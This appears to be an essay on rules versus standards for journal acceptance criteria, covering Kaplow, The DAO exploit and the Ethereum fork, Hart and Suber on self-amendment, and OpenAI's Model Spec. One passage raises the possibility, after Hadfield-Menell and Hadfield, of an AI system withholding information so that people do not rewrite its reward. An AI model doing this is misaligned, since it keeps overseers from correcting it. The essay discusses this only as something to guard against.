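Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit, but leave a court to decide afterwards what a standard requires, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule usually takes more work to write, but a standard is harder to apply because drivers and judges have to work out each time what is reasonable.

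Kaplow separates when a law's content is settled from how detailed the law is. A rule could set a different speed limit for every combination of weather, road and vehicle. A learned judge has billions of parameters, but training settles its content before anyone submits a paper, so in Kaplow's sense it is a rule. But it lacks one of the usual advantages of rules, because authors can't read it to find out what it requires.

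Suppose a detailed rule would cost a journal 10,000 to write and 5 per paper to apply, while referees applying a standard cost 50 per paper. The rule would save 45 per paper and recover its cost by the 223rd paper. But if the criteria last for only 200 papers, each rule saves 9,000 before it has to be replaced, and the journal loses 1,000 on every rule it writes.

If the journal can update the old rule for 2,000 instead of starting again, it loses 1,000 over the first 200 papers but gains 7,000 over every 200 papers after that. A contract that can be revised may therefore be worth writing even when one that can't be revised isn't, as long as each revision keeps most of it.

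Criteria don't usually lapse all at once, though. Suppose that the rule starts without errors, but the expected cost of its errors rises by an amount $d$ with each paper. If the journal replaces the rule after $T$ papers, the average cost per paper is

$$C(T) = \frac{10{,}000}{T} + 5 + \frac{dT}{2}.$$

The first term is the cost of drafting, which falls as the journal spreads it over more papers. The last is the average cost of errors, which grows as the rule gets older. The total is lowest when these two are equal, at

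$$T = \sqrt{\frac{20{,}000}{d}}.$$

If the share of wrong verdicts rises by one percentage point every 1,000 papers and each wrong verdict costs 2,000, then $d$ is 0.02. The journal should then replace the rule every 1,000 papers, at an average cost of 25 per paper, half what the referees cost. If the criteria change four times as fast, it should replace the rule every 500 papers, at an average cost of 45 per paper. If they change at slightly more than five times the original rate, the referees are cheaper however often the journal replaces the rule.

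How long a journal should keep a contract frozen depends on how fast its field changes. Even if every frozen contract goes wrong "in time", a journal could still save money by replacing its contract every thousand papers. These figures assume that referees never make mistakes, which favours the referees. But the journal needs to know how fast the rule's errors are growing, and it can find out only if people keep judging some papers themselves.

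### Code that was supposed to be final

In 2016 thousands of investors put money into The DAO, an investment fund whose contract had no provision for revision. The fund ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly run programs and record payments in a currency called ether. A program held the fund's ether, worth about $150 million, and the fund's terms stated that the program's code overrode any description of it in words.

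An investor could withdraw money by calling a function that sent the ether first and reduced the investor's recorded balance afterwards. The recipient could be another program that responded to each payment by requesting the money again before the balance changed. Someone entitled to 10 ether could therefore collect 10 ether thirty times. The network executed the code exactly as its programmers had written it, so on 17 June the attacker was able to use this method to take about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

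The fund's own rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87% supported taking the money back, although the owners of roughly 95% of all ether didn't vote. On 20 July most of the people who ran the network switched to new software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority rejected the change and kept the original chain of records running under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the money.

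Perhaps no criterion changed in this case, and if so, it isn't an example of a community rightly changing its criteria, as premise 2 of the renegotiation argument requires. The investors had always wanted a fund that paid each of them once, and on that view the code didn't match their intent, like the formal statements that express the wrong theorem. The minority had a point too, because many people had chosen Ethereum because nobody could rewrite its records. Most users probably hadn't considered whether protecting the records was more important than stopping a theft of this size. They had to decide that once the case arose, like H. L. A. Hart's officials faced with the toy car in the park.

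Their answer didn't give them a rule for later cases. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a shared program, which locked up more than 500,000 ether belonging to other people. The owners asked for a similar rescue, but the community decided against it. Nobody had agreed beforehand to a rule that fits both decisions, though someone could write one now, such as allowing a rescue only if a thief would otherwise profit.

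The fund's code had no clause letting anyone reverse the payments. People reversed them anyway by changing the software that ran the code, so the contract was final only as long as people chose to keep running the original software.

### What makes the highest rule valid

Hart reached a similar conclusion about law. A by-law is valid because a statute authorised the council to pass it, and the statute is valid because Parliament enacted it. But no further law validates the rule that what Parliament enacts is law. Hart calls this the rule of recognition, meaning the rule people in a legal system use to identify all its other rules. It exists because people use it. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, a study of how legal systems change their own rules for making changes, Suber describes this as authority by acceptance. He argues that if only rules could make rules valid, there would have to be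 an endless series of them or one that validated itself.

A contract for science could have the same structure, with criteria for papers, a clause for amending the criteria, and perhaps a clause for amending that clause. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought that the last step was logically impossible. Suber's *Self-Application* sets out Ross's argument, which in a simplified case runs as follows.

1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it.
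2. Three-quarters of the states have ratified a new clause, which requires four-fifths.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if four-fifths of the states ratify it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which can't happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. One reply is that the two clauses are in force at different times. Ross would answer that the new clause gets its authority from the old one, so the old one must remain a premise.

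Legislators ignore the problem. Suber (1990) reports in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* that 47 of the 50 American states have used their amendment clauses to change those same clauses. No court has struck down such a change as contradictory. Some legislators have declared rules unchangeable, but later legislators usually change them anyway, and the courts usually allow it. Suber concludes that law can tolerate paradox but can't tolerate rules that nobody may ever change.

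A programmer wouldn't even see a paradox, because a program can store its current rule as data and replace it:

$$R_{t+1} = \begin{cases} R' & \text{if } R_t \text{ accepts the proposal to adopt } R' \\ R_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A contract that revises itself is no more contradictory than an instruction to add 1 to a number and store the result in its place. The instruction stays the same each time it runs. Ross's solution was similar, an unwritten and permanent rule to obey the present amendment clause until it is replaced through its own procedure. So such a contract can have a part that never changes, which a machine can run.

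This still doesn't refute premise 4, that no fixed rule determines how the criteria should change. The instruction determines which changes take effect, but people have to propose them and vote on them. A rule requiring a two-thirds majority doesn't help a voter decide whether the trial with twenty patients needs a control group. The fixed part also lasts only as long as people accept it. Ethereum's software was a program of this kind, and most of its users changed it in 2016. Suber similarly holds that a change made outside the official procedure can become valid law if people accept it.

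Procedures can nevertheless last much longer than the criteria they govern. Americans have amended the federal constitution 27 times but have never formally amended its amendment clause. The procedures of science are younger. In 1936 Einstein withdrew a paper from the *Physical Review* because the editor had shown it to a referee, who had found a mistake in it. *Nature* did not start routinely sending papers to outside referees until 1973. Editors made refereeing compulsory without any higher rule of science authorising them to, and in time authors accepted it.

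Suber also turned the problem into a game, *Nomic*, in which changing the rules is a move. Some of the initial rules are "immutable", but that only means that the players must agree unanimously to make one of them mutable before they can amend it. A journal could similarly let editors change the page limit by a simple majority but require near unanimity to change the rule against inventing data. That would slow down careless changes to the most important criteria without claiming to make them permanent.

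### Accept if the panel has signed

A contract could also have a single clause that accepts a paper if and only if the panel has signed it. Suppose the panel has five members, each with a digital signing key. A short program can check whether a paper has valid signatures from at least three of them. This program is a formal checker that never has to change, and its verdicts are right for as long as the panel's are.

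As worded, the renegotiation argument is therefore too broad. It covers every frozen contract, including this one, which won't go wrong if the panel keeps up with the community. The argument should cover only contracts whose verdict depends on the work alone, with no new judgement from anyone.

The argument doesn't apply to the signature contract, because that contract contains no part of the standard. Its program only checks for the panel's signature, so it would reject every paper if the panel resigned. A 500-bit rule that captures the standard can reproduce 1,000 past decisions by itself. A 500-bit program that checks signatures also needs one bit from the panel for each paper, for a total of 1,500 bits, which is more than the 1,000 bits needed to list the decisions.

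Such a contract can still be useful because it prevents anyone from forging an acceptance and lets readers confirm who approved a paper. Many institutions that look rule-bound work this way. The rules for a doctorate may specify the number of examiners and the form they must sign, but barely describe what makes a thesis good.

Even this contract can go wrong, because it has to identify the panel by some formal mark. In 2015 all the editors of *Lingua*, a leading linguistics journal, resigned in a dispute with its publisher, Elsevier, and founded a new journal, *Glossa*. Elsevier kept the name *Lingua* and appointed new editors. A program that accepted whatever the editors of *Lingua* signed would have accepted the new editors' signatures, although many linguists thought the journal's real editors were now at *Glossa*. As with Ethereum, the formal procedure couldn't settle which successor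 was genuine.

### A judge that people keep retraining

A journal could combine a panel with a learned judge. Suppose referees judge a random 50 of every 1,000 submissions, a model trained on their verdicts judges the other 950, and the journal retrains the model on the latest verdicts every year. The retraining schedule and the training method could stay frozen. For every 1,000 submissions, this system needs 50 new human judgements, compared with 1,000 for the signature contract and none for a frozen judge.

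In that respect it differs from the other two only in degree. It also answers premise 4 fairly well if the premise is about foresight, because next year's referees will supply examples of next year's criteria, so nobody has to predict them. How often to retrain would depend on the field, since Spangher and colleagues' models became outdated much faster on press releases than on conference papers.

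This scheme is weakest on new kinds of paper. If ten of the 1,000 submissions are of a new kind, the chance that none of them is in the referees' sample is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The model would then judge all ten by criteria learned from other kinds of paper. The journal could send the most unusual papers to referees, but if a trained model picked them, it could miss the kinds of novelty it hadn't learned to recognise.

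The referees must also judge without seeing the model's scores. If they see the scores and tend to defer to them, the journal will retrain the model partly on the model's own scores, and the verdicts may look stable even though people no longer decide them.

On the stronger reading of premise 4, there is no fact about the right verdict on a new kind of paper until people have argued about it, so retraining on last year's arguments can't help the model judge the first papers of that kind. A retrained judge then differs in kind from a panel, because nobody has weighed the reasons for or against the other 950 papers. If a paper's merit is instead like a defendant's guilt, a fact that exists before anyone argues about it, the model could still be right about most of those papers, and the journal would need to keep referees mainly for checks and appeals.

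Someone must also have the right to correct the model. Retraining involves choices that are easy to mistake for technical details, such as how much weight to give older verdicts, whose verdicts to include, and what to do when two referees disagree. Doubling the weight on one group's verdicts changes the standard without anyone having argued for the change. An engineer who makes these choices has what Grossman, Hart and Moore called residual control, even if the journal didn't mean to give it to her.

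Hart's theory doesn't say clearly who that person should be. He rests the highest rule on acceptance, but Suber points out that Hart sometimes means acceptance by officials, sometimes by citizens and sometimes by both. For a journal, the officials would be its editors, and the citizens would be its authors and readers. The split at *Lingua* shows that a publisher can keep official control of a journal and lose much of the journal's community. A reasonable arrangement might let editors correct the model, require them to publish their reasons, and allow authors to appeal to people who had no part in training it.

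The model should not control which evidence it learns from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that a system which expects people to rewrite its reward will withhold information to keep the reward it has. Even if a scoring model for papers would not do this, it should not choose which of its verdicts people review, just as a court would not give a party to a case that kind of control.

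### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't cover every case in advance and so needs rulings and a process for amendment. The Spec has hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. A user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of him, but nobody can override the rule against helping to build a bomb.

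Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI also collects suggestions from the public. It wants the Spec to be open to revision without becoming "an unstable moving target". The journal calculated costs to find roughly the same compromise.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and the model is now supposed to adapt its style to what people prefer. Some defaults remain firmer. For example, a user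 can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't take a side merely because it guesses the user would like it to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that firm limits remain only where people need protection.

Kaplow's comparison suggests why a developer would drop detailed rules as its models improve. OpenAI had explained in March that some rules compensated for earlier models' limitations. One required them to show their working before answering a difficult calculation. Later models learned to do this in training. A detailed rule saves less when a model can apply a general standard easily and well. If the referees in the earlier example cost 10 per paper instead of 50, the journal's rule would save only 5 per paper and would not pay for itself until after the 2,000th.

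Other reasons for written rules don't weaken as models improve. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't determine how to weigh one value against another, and that people need a public text to cite when they disagree with a model's behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec is still far from a contract that a formal checker could apply. OpenAI tests its models on sample situations and acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow the Spec.

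The revision was also less radical than the new list of values suggests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. The company's "red line" principles are unchanged, and the order in which the model should obey conflicting instructions has barely changed. He objects that some of the retired guidance wasn't about style, such as a section asking the model to love humanity. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the Spec requires in hard cases. If he is right, models will have to use judgement in many hard cases even where the Spec appears to give guidance.

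Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, but OpenAI can change them. The revision turned one hard rule, a principle about controlling and reporting the side effects of a model's actions, into a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he mentions an opinion from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference. OpenAI's role as the writer of the Spec is the most permanent part of the arrangement, and it rests on OpenAI's control of its models rather than on anything in the text.

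Under the new version, the model should also consider what a user might want after further thought, and raise the matter where appropriate. But it must not treat a decision it predicts the user will make as one the user has already made. The same applies to instructions from OpenAI, including those in the Spec. Even a model that could predict the next revision perfectly would therefore have to follow the current one until OpenAI changed it.
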